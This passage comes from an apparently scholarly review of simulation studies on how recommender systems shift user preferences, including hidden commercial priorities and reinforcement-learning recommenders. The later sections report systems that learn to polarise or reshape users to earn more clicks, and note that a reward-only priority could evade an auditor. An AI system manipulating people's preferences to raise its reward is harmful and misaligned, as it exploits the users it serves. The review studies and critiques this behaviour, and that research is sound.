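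The simulation includes no evidence about how reading changes taste. Some people who read 17 thrillers in a row would want more of them and others would be bored of the genre, but the model adds 1 to the count either way. If boredom were common, the true preference shift could go in the opposite direction from the measured one.

In other models, such as the one in *Algorithmic Drift* (2024), simulated users have some resistance to the recommender and some inertia in relying on its suggestions. The paper also introduces two new measures of how far users' preferences drift over time, so a researcher can vary the resistance and see how much the drift depends on it.

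The thesis also measures harm by the size of the shift. By that standard, the benchmark system harms its readers too, because their vectors move by 2.58%. Mondragón Briseño acknowledges that ranking books may do more good than harm.

### What happens when readers know

The code gives thrillers their top score only if the reader is uninformed. Informed readers get the same list as in the benchmark condition, so the model assumes that disclosure works perfectly for everyone who receives it. The fall from 9.79% to 4.01% is therefore not evidence that disclosure protects people.

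Mondragón Briseño compares this to a shopper who scrolls past the sponsored results, but admits that real people will sometimes choose promoted items even when they know about the priority. Measuring how often they do would require experiments with people. Mondragón Briseño nevertheless suggests explaining recommendations to users to reduce the effect, advice that the simulation can't support.

The 4.01% is also hard to reconcile with the design. Readers don't affect each other unless social influence is on. If half of them see the thriller list and half see the benchmark list, the average shift should be halfway between 2.58% and 9.79%, or about 6.2%. The model would produce a 4.01% shift if only about 20% of readers saw the thriller list. Mondragón Briseño notes that the reduction isn't proportional but doesn't explain why.

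Chance could account for part of the gap, because the program seems to have informed the same readers in all 20 runs, and the other half may have been unusually hard to shift. The popularity of individual books suggests a different explanation. Readers who see only thrillers can't pick the three fiction books that were most popular in the benchmark condition, so those books should have lost about half of their readers. They lost only 17% to 19%, and the most popular one went from 84.6 readers to 68.6. Thriller number 205 should have had about 70 readers, which would have made it the most popular book. It wasn't in the top three, so it had fewer than 66. (These counts include people who had read a book before the simulation started, but the average book appeared on only one or two records.)

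It seems likely that fewer readers saw the thriller list than the thesis reports, but the cause isn't established. The printed code passes the share of uninformed readers to two data-preparation functions that the thesis doesn't print. If both functions applied the share, only a quarter of the readers would have been uninformed. The expected shift would then be 4.4%, which is closer to the reported figure but doesn't match it.

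Mondragón Briseño suggests that following like-minded readers counteracts the priority, because the shift fell slightly further, to 3.64%, with social influence. But thriller number 205 had about 106 readers in this condition. At most 75 people were uninformed, so around 30 informed readers must have read it, presumably because someone they followed had. So the hidden priority reached people who knew about it and whose own lists left it out.

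The main experiment also has no condition with social influence and no priority, so the 3.64% has no baseline. In the sensitivity analysis, informing half of the readers reduced the shift when social influence was off but seemed to increase it when social influence was on. It's hard to draw any conclusion about social influence from these results.

### Comparing the model with real reading

As an outside check, Mondragón Briseño points out that the four average shifts lie between 0% and 10%, as in a simulation by Zhu and colleagues. This check is weak because the studies measure change differently, and two simulations can agree without either resembling real people.

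A better check would be to start the model with people's early records and see whether it predicts what they read next. Mondragón Briseño wanted to do this but reports that the Goodreads data contain no dates. The file used in the thesis has none, but fuller records exist. In *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025) analysed dated interactions from the same 876,145 users between 2007 and 2017. They found that the average variety of genres in a user's monthly activity was fairly stable until about 2012 and then declined.

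A researcher could use those dates to calculate how far real readers' genre vectors moved over 500 days and compare the result with the 2.58% in the benchmark condition. A similar figure would suggest that the model's ordinary drift is about right. It wouldn't validate the 9.79%, because the records don't show what would have happened under a hidden priority for thrillers.

The simulation's largest shifts are among casual readers with a handful of books on record, but this result is also open to doubt because Goodreads wouldn't have given them algorithmic recommendations. Vaez Barenji and colleagues explain that the site introduced these in 2011 and offered them to users who had rated at least 20 books.

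Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, simulated children's music listening from their observed preferences and compared it with what children went on to play. Their findings led them to question how reliable the behavioural assumptions in such simulations are. The thesis assumes that readers take whatever the list offers and that their tastes change accordingly. This assumption is simpler than most and has not yet been tested against real behaviour over time.

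## Agent-based models whose users judge, distrust or resist recommendations

In other agent-based models, simulated users can do some things that the readers in the book-recommender model can't, such as turn an item down, lose trust in the recommender or go elsewhere. Steering then tends to achieve less or cost the operator more. How much less it achieves depends heavily on what users know about an item and when they find out.

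### Choosing by taste

Researchers have audited YouTube with bots that blindly follow its recommendations, and found that the bots reach increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But studies of real browsing records suggest that people mostly reach extreme videos in other ways, such as links from other websites. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a small model to show how both findings could be true.

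The model has 600 users, ordered from political left to right, and 600 videos on five topics from Far Left to Far Right. Each user has a fixed utility for each video, a number for how much the user values it. The two extreme topics are niche, so a few users value them highly and most hardly value them. The recommender offers each user 20 videos at a time, based on what the ten users with the most similar histories have watched.

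The simulation first runs for a while to fill the system with viewing records. Then the program erases one user's history, puts a single video in its place and lets the user continue under one of two choice rules. A blind user picks any of the 20 videos with equal probability. A user with tastes picks in proportion to utility:

P(j) = m(j) / Σ m(k)

Here m(j) is the utility of video j to this user, and the sum runs over the 20 videos on the list.

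When blind users start from a Far Right video, the share of Far Right videos in their recommendations rises from about 13% to about 17% over 20 steps. Users who choose by taste never pick extreme videos more often than they would from the whole catalogue without a recommender, and on average they pick them less often.

The rise for blind users is also smaller than it may sound. Far Right videos make up 75 of the 600 videos in the catalogue, or 12.5%, so blind users start at about the level a random list would give them and end about a third above it.

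The model has no hidden priority, but its choice rule can be applied to one. Suppose a reader gets a utility of 9 from any crime novel and 1 from any romance, and a shop shows 20 books. If 10 of them are romances, a reader who chooses blindly picks a romance 50% of the time, and one who chooses by taste does so only 10% of the time. With 19 romances, the figures are 95% and 68%. With 20, both readers always pick a romance, because the rule requires them to pick a book.

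So taste protects people well if the list still has a reasonable number of items they like. Taste would have made little difference in the book-recommender model, where thrillers probably filled the whole list.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an "existence proof". They show that one plausible set of numbers can reproduce the pattern, but they didn't test others. Users' tastes are fixed in the model, so it can't be used to study preference shifts. Users are also assumed to know what a video is worth to them before they watch it, which is more realistic for a political video with a blunt title than for a novel.

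### Losing trust

Films and novels are experience goods, which people can judge only after consuming them. People may therefore accept the first few recommendations that put a hidden priority ahead of their tastes. They are protected later because they stop trusting the recommender. Ghanem, Leitner and Jannach (2022), in *Balancing Consumer and Business Value of Recommender Systems*, tested whether this loss of trust makes steering self-defeating.

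Their model has one provider, 9,742 films and 610 viewers, whose starting records come from the film-rating site MovieLens. The provider ranks films by

score = ω × predicted rating + (1 − ω) × profit

Ratings and profits both run from 0 to 5. The program draws each film's profit at random, and viewers never see it, so profit is a hidden priority. Dividing the formula by ω gives fit plus a weight times the priority, where the weight is (1 − ω)/ω. At ω = 0.9 the weight is 0.11, and a film with the highest possible profit can rank above a film of average profit that the viewer would like up to 0.28 stars more. At ω = 0.5 the weight is 1, and the gap can be as large as 2.5 stars.

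In each of 1,000 steps, every viewer gets a list of ten films:

1. The viewer decides whether to watch anything. In the basic version, the probability of watching equals the viewer's trust in the provider.
2. A viewer who does watch picks a film by its position on the list.
3. The film turns out to be worth its predicted rating plus some random noise. The viewer compares this with a threshold, which is normally the value of a film at the 75th percentile of everything the viewer hasn't seen.
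4. The program squares the difference and adds it to the viewer's total of good experiences, G, if the film beat the threshold, or bad experiences, B, if it didn't. Trust is then G / (G + B).

The provider also recalculates its predictions every 100 steps, using ratings that viewers sometimes leave.

Suppose a viewer has G = 6 and B = 4, so trust is 0.6, and the threshold is 3.8 stars. A promoted film worth 2.8 stars adds 1 to B, and trust falls to about 0.55. A film worth 4.0 stars adds only 0.04 to G, so the viewer would need 38 such films to get back to 0.6. The effects differ this much because squaring a film's distance from the threshold gives large gaps far more weight than small ones.

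After 1,000 steps, the strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Trust | Total profit, compared with ω = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit only (ω = 1) | 0.80–0.85 | – |
| Mostly fit (ω = 0.9) | 0.80–0.85 | about 20% more |
| Balanced (ω = 0.5) | Much lower | about 20% more |
| Profit only (ω = 0) | Lowest, after an early collapse | about 26% less |

In this model, heavy steering is self-defeating, but a provider that secretly gives profit a small weight earns more than an honest one and keeps about the same level of trust. Trust therefore limits how much weight a provider can secretly give to profit, but gives it no reason to stop.

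The balanced strategy's result depends on when the simulation stops. It earns more than the honest strategy early on, but its profit per step then declines as viewers lose trust, so its lead would probably shrink in a longer run. When Ghanem and colleagues raised viewers' expectations to the 95th percentile, the balanced strategy finished behind the mostly-fit one.

Ghanem and colleagues also let viewers post a thumbs up or down on social media, which can raise or lower other viewers' probability of watching, up to a fixed limit. Ranking by profit alone earns 26% less than ranking by fit when there is no social media, 8% less when the limit is 0.05, and 17% less when it is 0.5. They conclude that social media reinforces the penalty for steering, but a small amount of social influence seems to reduce it. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

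Some of the model's assumptions probably make steering look harder than it is. Viewers compare each film with the best quarter of the films they haven't seen, although they have no obvious way of knowing how good those are. If people instead judged a recommender by what it usually shows them, a provider that always steered might lower their expectations and keep their trust.

Other assumptions make steering look easier. The model assumes that profit is unrelated to fit, so its catalogue of nearly 10,000 films has plenty that are both lucrative and suitable. If the lucrative films tended to be worse, even a small weight on profit could do noticeable damage.

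How fast trust falls is partly an artefact of the data. G and B start as counts of a viewer's past ratings above and below average, and the average viewer has about 164 ratings. For someone with that many, a film that falls a full star below the threshold lowers trust by less than half a percentage point. Such a slow decline may well be realistic for a provider's long-standing customers, but these viewers built up their ratings on MovieLens, not with the simulated provider.

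In this model, the programmers decided that disappointment reduces trust. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) specifies less of the users' response in advance. Its users learn by trial and error what each action tends to earn them after each recommendation. A recommendation counts as "aligned" if following it has come to have the highest expected payoff of any action. Users can learn to ignore a recommendation that serves them badly, and some may end up with none that they would follow.

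### Leaving and switching

The viewers in the trust model can watch less, but they can't cancel their accounts, and there is no rival provider. Ghanem and colleagues list both omissions as topics for later work.

*Decoupled Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates consumers who choose among several recommenders. In each round, a consumer consults one recommender, picks an item from its list and then updates their preference among the recommenders. All the recommenders can recommend the same items, so they compete only on selection and ranking. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) summarises a simulation by Buhayh and colleagues in which consumers could switch between a general recommender and one that specialised in a single niche genre. Consumers with niche tastes and suppliers of niche items both benefited.

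Neither simulation, as described, includes a hidden priority. Competition could plausibly help against one, because a provider that steers would lose customers as well as some of their viewing, and because a second list would give people something to compare with the first. Someone whose usual shop puts romances on top might notice that another shop doesn't, even though it has the same catalogue and a similar record of their purchases. This wouldn't help if every shop sold its top places.

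Moving items down also has less effect when users can find them elsewhere. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that people who want extreme videos and don't get them from recommendations turn to subscriptions or other websites.

### Resisting one's own drift

In the models so far, users react to bad recommendations. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, study people who react to changes in themselves. Each person has an opinion between −1 and 1, which could also stand for a taste in films, and an "innate" opinion that they start with. If they click on a recommendation, their opinion becomes

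a × innate opinion + b × friends' average opinion + (1 − a − b) × position of the content

If they skip it, the content drops out of the formula and the other two weights increase proportionally so that they add up to 1.

A passive user clicks on recommendations with a fixed probability. A reactive user starts with the same probability but divides it by a constant, κ, whenever their opinion is at least δ away from their innate opinion. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would move a reactive user's opinion further than δ from the innate one, their probability of clicking eventually falls to zero.

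To see how much this helps, take a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, which are values from one of their experiments. Everyone starts at −1, and the platform always recommends content at 1. The formulas give these long-run averages:

| User | Long-run opinion |
|---|---|
| Always clicks, like all of their friends | 0.11 |
| Clicks 90% of the time | 0.02 |
| Reactive, with friends who always click | −0.78 |

The reactive user avoids nearly four-fifths of the drift. The remaining drift comes through friends, who keep clicking and pass on the recommender's influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents an earlier model with one user and no social network, in which a user who stops clicking returns fully to their innate opinion.

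The reactive user's resistance leaves them with no content. If each click is worth 1 and users weigh the value of clicking against how far their opinion has moved, the reactive policy is better in this example only for users who put less than about 47% of the weight on content. The platform loses the reactive user's clicks, but its overall click rate hardly changes because the other 99 users always click.

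The opinions in this model are more like moods than preferences. With the numbers above, one click moves the reactive user from −0.78 to 0.11, and one skip moves them back. The formula barely depends on the user's previous opinion, so quick and complete recovery is built into the model. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh justify the pull towards the innate opinion with hedonic adaptation, the idea that people return to a baseline after a temporary change.

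The fall to zero also depends on the rule that users can lower their probability of clicking but never raise it. In the example, with δ = 0.3 and κ = 1.2, every click lowers this probability, and 13 clicks are enough to bring it from 0.9 to below 0.1. If users could recover and start clicking again, they might settle at a moderate level instead.

Reactive users need to notice that they have changed, but they don't need to know that a hidden priority exists. To notice the change, they must remember accurately what they used to think, which may be difficult if the change is slow. The rule also treats every change as unwelcome, so it would stop someone from growing to love a genre they were glad to discover.

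Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, reach a less reassuring result with users who can like, dislike or ignore what they see. The recommender learns from likes and viewing time, but only viewing time affects the user's opinion. If x is the user's opinion and c is the position of the content, both between −1 and 1, the share of a video that the user watches is

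w = 1 / (1 + e^(−5xc))

and the user's next opinion is

0.9 × [w × c + (1 − w) × x] + 0.1 × initial opinion

A user at −0.8 who is shown a video at 1 watches 2% of it and moves only to −0.77, while a neutral user watches half of it and moves to 0.45. The video therefore shifts undecided users far more than users who strongly disagree with it. This fits the finding that making a choice mostly changes preferences that were already weak.

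Davidson and Ye simulated 500 users for 1,000 steps and repeated each setting 50 times. When the recommender concentrated on whatever had engaged each user most, the spread of opinions in an initially neutral population grew by about 34%, and a measure of extremism rose by about 69%. Both measures fell slightly in populations that were already polarised.

These runs had no hidden priority, but one shows how a uniform feed could affect opinions. A single type of content, with a position of 0.1, went viral, and from about step 800 the system recommended it to everyone. Most opinions ended up between 0.1 and 0.2. Davidson and Ye also describe a 2019 model by Perra and Rocha that comes closer to a deliberate priority. When that model's system pushed one position into people's timelines, opinions quickly moved towards it.

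### Drift without a hidden priority

People's recorded choices also drift when nobody is steering them. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulates two years of purchases by 2,191 Amazon customers under seven ordinary recommenders. The adoption rate is the probability that a customer picks from a list of 20 recommended product categories, in proportion to the recommender's scores. Otherwise the customer chooses independently from a set that is 40% generally popular categories, 40% the customer's own regular purchases and 20% unfamiliar ones. The recommenders retrain every month.

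The main measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if purchases are spread evenly and approaches 1 if they are concentrated on very few items. As the adoption rate rose from 0 to 1, the average coefficient for individual customers fell by 11% to 35%, so on average each customer's purchases became more evenly spread. But with most recommenders, the combined purchases of all customers became more concentrated.

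The overlap between customers' purchases depended heavily on the algorithm. On average, it rose by 110% under LightGCN, which ended up recommending only the 20 most popular categories, and fell by 33% under NeuMF. An outsider who saw customers' purchases becoming more alike could easily suspect a hidden priority when the company had only changed its algorithm.

Customers who bought little were hardly affected, but in the book-recommender model casual readers shifted most. The two measures behave differently for people with short records, so it isn't clear that either result is strong evidence of how easily such people are influenced.

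In a 2026 follow-up using data on Amazon purchases and music listening, Barlacchi and colleagues tracked each simulation month by month. They found that individual purchases became less even over time at every adoption rate, and therefore call the earlier gain in individual diversity "illusory".

That seems too strong. The adoption rates they tested include zero, where customers ignore the recommender. If purchases narrow at a similar pace with and without recommendations, the recommender isn't the cause. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which keeps offering people what they already buy. The effect of recommendations has to be measured by comparing adoption rates at the same date, and in most cases individual purchases were still more even with recommendations than without them.

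The Gini coefficient is also an awkward measure of a person's diversity, because it covers only products the person has bought at least once. Someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times scores 0, the most even score possible. If they then try five new products once each, their score rises to 0.38, which makes them appear less diverse even though they have now bought seven products instead of two.

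The rise in concentration across all users is a more robust result. In the follow-up's Amazon data, the collective coefficient under one algorithm, SpectralCF, rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. Under the same algorithm, raising the adoption rate from 0.2 to 0.8 increased coffee sales by 36% and reduced sales of electrical outlets by 86%. The changes were much smaller in the music data.

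Holzleitner and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simpler choice rule. Their simulated users pick one of 30 recommended items at random and nearly always rate it highly. Over 50 rounds of recommending and retraining, almost every algorithm tested came to spread its recommendations less evenly across the catalogue. Since these users have no tastes and ignore an item's position in the list, the concentration must come from the algorithms and the retraining.

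Holzleitner and colleagues also tested two re-ranking methods, one that boosts less popular items and one that matches the popularity of recommended items to that of the user's past choices. On a large set of film ratings, both kept reducing the bias towards popular items for all 50 rounds, but only at fairly high strengths. On a sparser dataset, they sometimes had little effect. The boost for less popular items is technically very close to a hidden priority, so this is some evidence that retraining doesn't remove the effect of a constant bonus. Both methods stayed switched on throughout, so the effect might not last without them.

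### Which assumptions matter

| Model | How users pick | Can they distrust, refuse or leave? | Does preference change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mondragón Briseño | By position | No | Yes, with every book | A priority for thrillers moves the taste measure by 9.79%, against 2.58% without it |
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | At random or by utility | No | No | Users with tastes pick fewer extreme videos than they would unaided |
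| Ghanem and colleagues | By position, if they watch at all | They can distrust and watch less | No | Heavy steering loses money and light steering makes money |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Click with some probability | They can stop clicking | Yes, but it springs back | Reactive users avoid most of the drift |
| Davidson and Ye | Watch agreeable content for longer | They can watch less | Yes, with a weak pull back | Neutral populations polarise |
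| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2026 | From the list at a fixed rate, otherwise independently | Only at that fixed rate | No separate measure of taste | Purchases often concentrate on fewer items |
| Holzleitner and colleagues | At random | No | No | Recommendations concentrate on fewer items |

Much of the difference between the models' results on steering is explained by when users can judge an item. If they can judge it beforehand, a hidden priority fails immediately unless the prioritised items fill most of the list. If they can judge it only afterwards, the priority works until their trust is low. In the book-recommender model, users never judge the item, and the priority works indefinitely.

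None of the models explains where users' tastes come from, and most of the other limits on steering are also assumed. The trust model assumes that disappointing films reduce trust, but the most profitable amount of steering emerges from the simulation. Distrust emerges only when users learn from their payoffs whether to follow recommendations. Reactive users resist because their rule requires it, but the influence that still reaches them through friends results from how the network works. In most of the models, users cannot leave for a competitor.

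Most of these models also give every user the same rule, although real people probably differ a lot in how readily they follow advice. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a travel simulation in which people differ in trust and desire for autonomy, and their willingness to follow suggestions changes over time. If users differ in these ways, a hidden priority could have a small average effect but still affect a minority of people considerably.

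The models in which preferences change differ on whether the change would outlast the prioritisation. In the book-recommender model, a promoted book stays on the reader's record permanently, and only other books can dilute its effect. In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, people's preferences start to drift back as soon as they stop clicking. Each result follows directly from the model's formula for updating preferences, so a bookshop could not use either model to predict whether its readers would still want romances a year after it stopped promoting them.

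## Simulations of recommenders that learn to change users

In most of the models described so far, a programmer decided which items the system would favour. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to favour items that nobody chose to prioritise, if showing them changes users in a way that raises its reward later. Several groups have built simulations in which this happens fairly reliably.

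### How changing users can pay off

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise

J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at each step (for example, 1 for a click and 0 for no click), E is an average over possible outcomes, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the next click counts, and if γ is close to 1, a click next month counts almost as much as a click now.

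Suppose a reader clicks on recommended crime novels 60% of the time and recommended romances 40% of the time, and that seeing one romance raises the rate for romances to 90%. Real tastes change more slowly, but a sudden change keeps the example to two steps.

| What the system shows | Clicks at step 1 | Clicks at step 2 | J with γ = 0 | J with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, then crime | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
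| Romance, then romance | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The short-horizon system shows crime, while the long-horizon system shows romance, giving up 0.2 clicks now to gain 0.3 later. It would do so for any γ above two-thirds. If the reader's tastes were fixed, two romances would earn only 0.8 clicks, so the whole advantage comes from changing the reader's tastes. A smaller change needs a longer horizon. If the chance of a click on romance rose only to 65%, the system would gain 0.05 clicks at each later step and would need five such steps to come out ahead.

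The short-horizon system has no incentive to change the reader, but it can still do so. Suppose the reader initially clicks on romances 61% of the time. The system shows a romance because it is more likely to get a click today, the click rate rises to 90%, and the system keeps showing romances. Unlike a system with an incentive to change the reader, it would have shown the same books to someone whose tastes couldn't change.

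Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, give two reasons why some tastes may be easier to satisfy than others. A platform may have more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with lukewarm ones.

*Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) shows the same trade-off in a simulation of 20 rounds. The simulated users have a limited time budget, which lasts longer if they see high-quality documents, and average quality differs between ten topics. A strategy that planned ahead got fewer clicks in the first nine rounds than one that followed users' initial tastes, but more from the tenth round on. Overall, users clicked on 38.6% of the planning strategy's recommendations, compared with 36.3% of the other's. But only 28% of the clicks under the planning strategy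 were on users' initial favourites, compared with 67% under the other. The planning strategy tends to move users towards better documents, though, so some might be glad of the change.

It isn't clear how many real systems look this far ahead. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) notes that companies commonly train recommenders to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, but it also describes work at Spotify on a model that forecasts the strength of a user's future listening habit with an item. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method that rewards a recommender for early signals of retention, because retention itself takes too long to observe. It reports gains in engagement and retention in long-running online tests. Those gains could mean that the users changed, or just that the recommendations got better.

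### Polarising users to get clicks

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) calls the problem "user tampering" and defines it with a causal diagram. In the simplest version, the system uses its record of past recommendations and clicks to make a recommendation, then gets a reward that depends on how the record changes.

This leaves out the user. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable for interests that the record doesn't capture. It also needs an arrow from recommendations to later interests, because what people read can change what interests them.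 The result is a path that runs

recommendation → later interests → later clicks → reward

User tampering is "learnable" if the system can affect users' interests and would get more reward by doing so. The system "exploits" it only if, in at least one situation, it learned to recommend something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on interests. Because learnability shows only that tampering is possible, showing that it happened requires comparing a training run in which recommendations affect interests with one in which they don't.

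Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed of 30 political posts. At each step, the system picks a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users range from strong left to strong right, and each has a separate click probability for each source. The strong-left user starts at 40% for left-wing posts and 10% for the others. Every time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their click probability for left-wing posts rises by a factor p, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users become more likely to click right-wing posts in the same way when they see left-wing ones, and the centrist's click probabilities don't change.

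The paper requires only that p be greater than 1 on average. Suppose it is always 1.2. A system that shows the strong-left user 30 left-wing posts gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows four right-wing posts first, it gets an average of 0.4 clicks from those, but the user then clicks on left-wing posts 75% of the time. The remaining 26 posts, all left-wing, bring in 19.5 clicks, for a total of 19.9, about two-thirds more than before.

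The system learned a similar strategy using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. For about the first quarter of the feed, it mostly showed users centrist posts and posts from their own side to test their responses. It then showed them mostly posts from the opposing side, before returning mostly to their own side for the second half. It also used this strategy on four kinds of user that were not in its training, but not on the centrist user.

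Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a cruder system, which recommends at random for the first third of the feed and then sticks with whichever source has had the best click rate. It earned similar rewards, so they conclude that a system can do about as well without exploiting user tampering. They note, however, that the cruder system may show a few polarising posts by chance.

This caveat matters more than they suggest. Ten random posts include about three from the opposing side, and with p = 1.2, three are enough to raise the strong-left user's click probability from 40% to 69%. The cruder system therefore also gets more clicks by polarising users, and its results don't show that a harmless system would do as well. A better comparison would be with a system trained on users who can't change, as in their own definition. The centrist partly fills this gap, since this is the only user the system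 can't polarise, and the system treats this user differently from the rest.

One possible remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user's original interests predicts, instead of the clicks it actually gets. But a user who became interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender would keep getting very little political content.

They also suggest dividing the recommender into parts that represent different groups, and using reinforcement learning for every group except users. This might not help if one of the other groups is suppliers. A system trained to maximise a publisher's romance sales over several months is rewarded for turning people into romance readers, whatever the part representing readers does.

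### Polarising users on purpose

In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) examines what happens if the operator wants users to change. This master's thesis, inspired by an early version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper, comes closest of these studies to modelling a hidden priority that someone chose.

Each user has a political belief between −1 (left) and 1 (right), and the system recommends up to 500 posts from seven categories between far left and far right. Users are more likely to click on posts close to their own belief. If they keep seeing posts they don't click on, they become dissatisfied and may leave. Each post also changes the user's belief by

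k × d(1 − d²)

where d is the position of the post minus the user's belief. The multiplier k is larger for users who are easily influenced or have clicked a lot, and smaller when a user near one of the extremes is moving further out.

Posts less than 1 away attract users, and posts further away repel them. For a user at 0.3, a post at 0.8 has d = 0.5 and moves the user 0.375k to the right. A post at −0.9 has d = −1.2, so it repels the user and also moves them to the right, by 0.528k.

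Sparr trained three systems with the same learning algorithm but different rewards. The first got a point for any click, the second only for clicks on far-left or far-right posts, and the third only for clicks on posts in the three middle categories. Sparr then tested these systems and two others on 1,000 simulated users. One of the others recommended at random, and the other was a hand-written system that found each user's favourite category and kept recommending it.

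| System | Click rate | Users who left |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme posts | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks on moderate posts | 51% | 23% |

The polarising system moved most users' beliefs to about −0.8 or 0.8, while most ended up near −0.25 or 0.25 under the depolarising system. The right comparison for both is the system rewarded for any click, which also changed users' beliefs, gathering them around −0.5 and 0.25.

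Sparr considers the lost clicks and users a strong argument against deploying such systems. This seems right for the depolarising system, but with the polarising system the operator lost only one percentage point in clicks and three in users, a small loss for anyone with a political motive. The loss of users was larger than average among centrists, close to half of whom left.

Those departures also affect measurement. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe earlier work by Krueger and colleagues, who point out that a system can change its audience either by changing its existing users or by attracting more users who are easy to serve. Losing users who are hard to serve has much the same effect as attracting easy ones. A platform whose centrists have left will look more polarised even if nobody's beliefs have changed.

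The operator in Sparr's simulation only has to decide which clicks to reward. The system learns what users believe and how to change it, so the operator doesn't need to know either. A bookshop could set up its recommender the same way by rewarding it only for romance sales.

The result would look different from a fixed bonus, which puts romances at the top from the first day. Sparr's polarising system first showed moderate users moderate posts from their own side, which increased their engagement, and later showed them extreme posts. An auditor who looked at a new user's list might find nothing unusual.

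### Estimating a shift and penalising it

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate how a new recommender would change users before they launch it. The method has three steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what people chose, preferably from many different recommenders.
2. Train a neural network to infer each user's current preferences from their history. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a choice rule that turns preferences into choices, and train the network until the choices it predicts match the recorded ones.
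3. Let the new recommender produce a list, draw a simulated choice from it, add both to the user's history, and repeat.

The company then compares the predicted changes with "safe shifts", changes it has some reason to trust. Carroll and colleagues use two versions of safe shifts, no change at all and the change users would undergo with random recommendations, which they call natural. The size of the shift is the engagement the chosen items get under the user's new preferences, minus the engagement the same items would have got under the safe ones.

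To discourage unsafe shifts, they change what the recommender maximises:

engagement + ν₁ × (engagement under initial tastes) + ν₂ × (engagement under natural tastes)

In the two-step example, with ν₂ set to 0 for simplicity, two crime novels get 1.2 clicks and would get the same number under the reader's initial tastes, for a total of 1.2 + 1.2ν₁. Two romances get 1.3 clicks but would have got only 0.8 under the initial tastes, for a total of 1.3 + 0.8ν₁. Crime is the better choice whenever ν₁ is above 0.25.

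A penalty like this discourages changing users, but a large enough gain in engagement can still outweigh it. The limit that Kanwal and Tran propose is stricter, because no amount of engagement can justify exceeding it.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. The data were 10,000 histories of ten steps each. Each user's preferences are represented as an angle on a circle, and all the users start near 130°. Their choices are most predictable when their preferences are near 270°, with a weaker peak at 80°, so a recommender gets more engagement by moving them there. The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their preferences and tend to choose ones they expect the available options to satisfy.

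The following results are for systems trained directly on these users, with equal weights on all three terms:

| System | Engagement | Under initial tastes | Under natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

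The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but with items that users would have found worthless at the start. The short-horizon system also changed users considerably, despite having no incentive to.

The penalty worked, but it reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, leaving it 8% below the ordinary short-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company would have little commercial reason to accept it. The penalised system has the highest sum, as expected, because the researchers trained it to maximise that sum.

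Carroll and colleagues also ran a harder test, checking whether the method still works when the company has only the neural network's estimates to rely on. They trained the long-horizon systems on users simulated by the network, then scored them on the true users. The penalised system scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36, so errors in the network did little to weaken the penalty.

The network was less accurate at estimating the size of shifts. For the unpenalised long-horizon system trained on the true users, the real shift away from initial tastes was 7.57 and the estimate was 4.30. The network still ranked the systems in the right order, so it could help decide which of two recommenders changes people more. But a company that relied on the estimate itself would have thought the shift was little more than half its real size.

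The method could be applied to a hand-written priority with the benchmark ranking as the safe baseline. This might work better than random recommendations, which drove away all of Sparr's users within 80 steps. But the choice rule is especially important when the priority is hidden. If the rule ignores the position effect, clicks on a promoted romance will be counted as evidence of a taste for romance, and the network's estimates will show a preference shift where there may be none. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up fairly well with one somewhat wrong choice rule, and that wrong rules tend to predict choices less accurately, so a company has some chance of noticing the error.

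No one appears to have published a test of the penalty on real users. The more recent work on long-term engagement at real companies is about increasing it.

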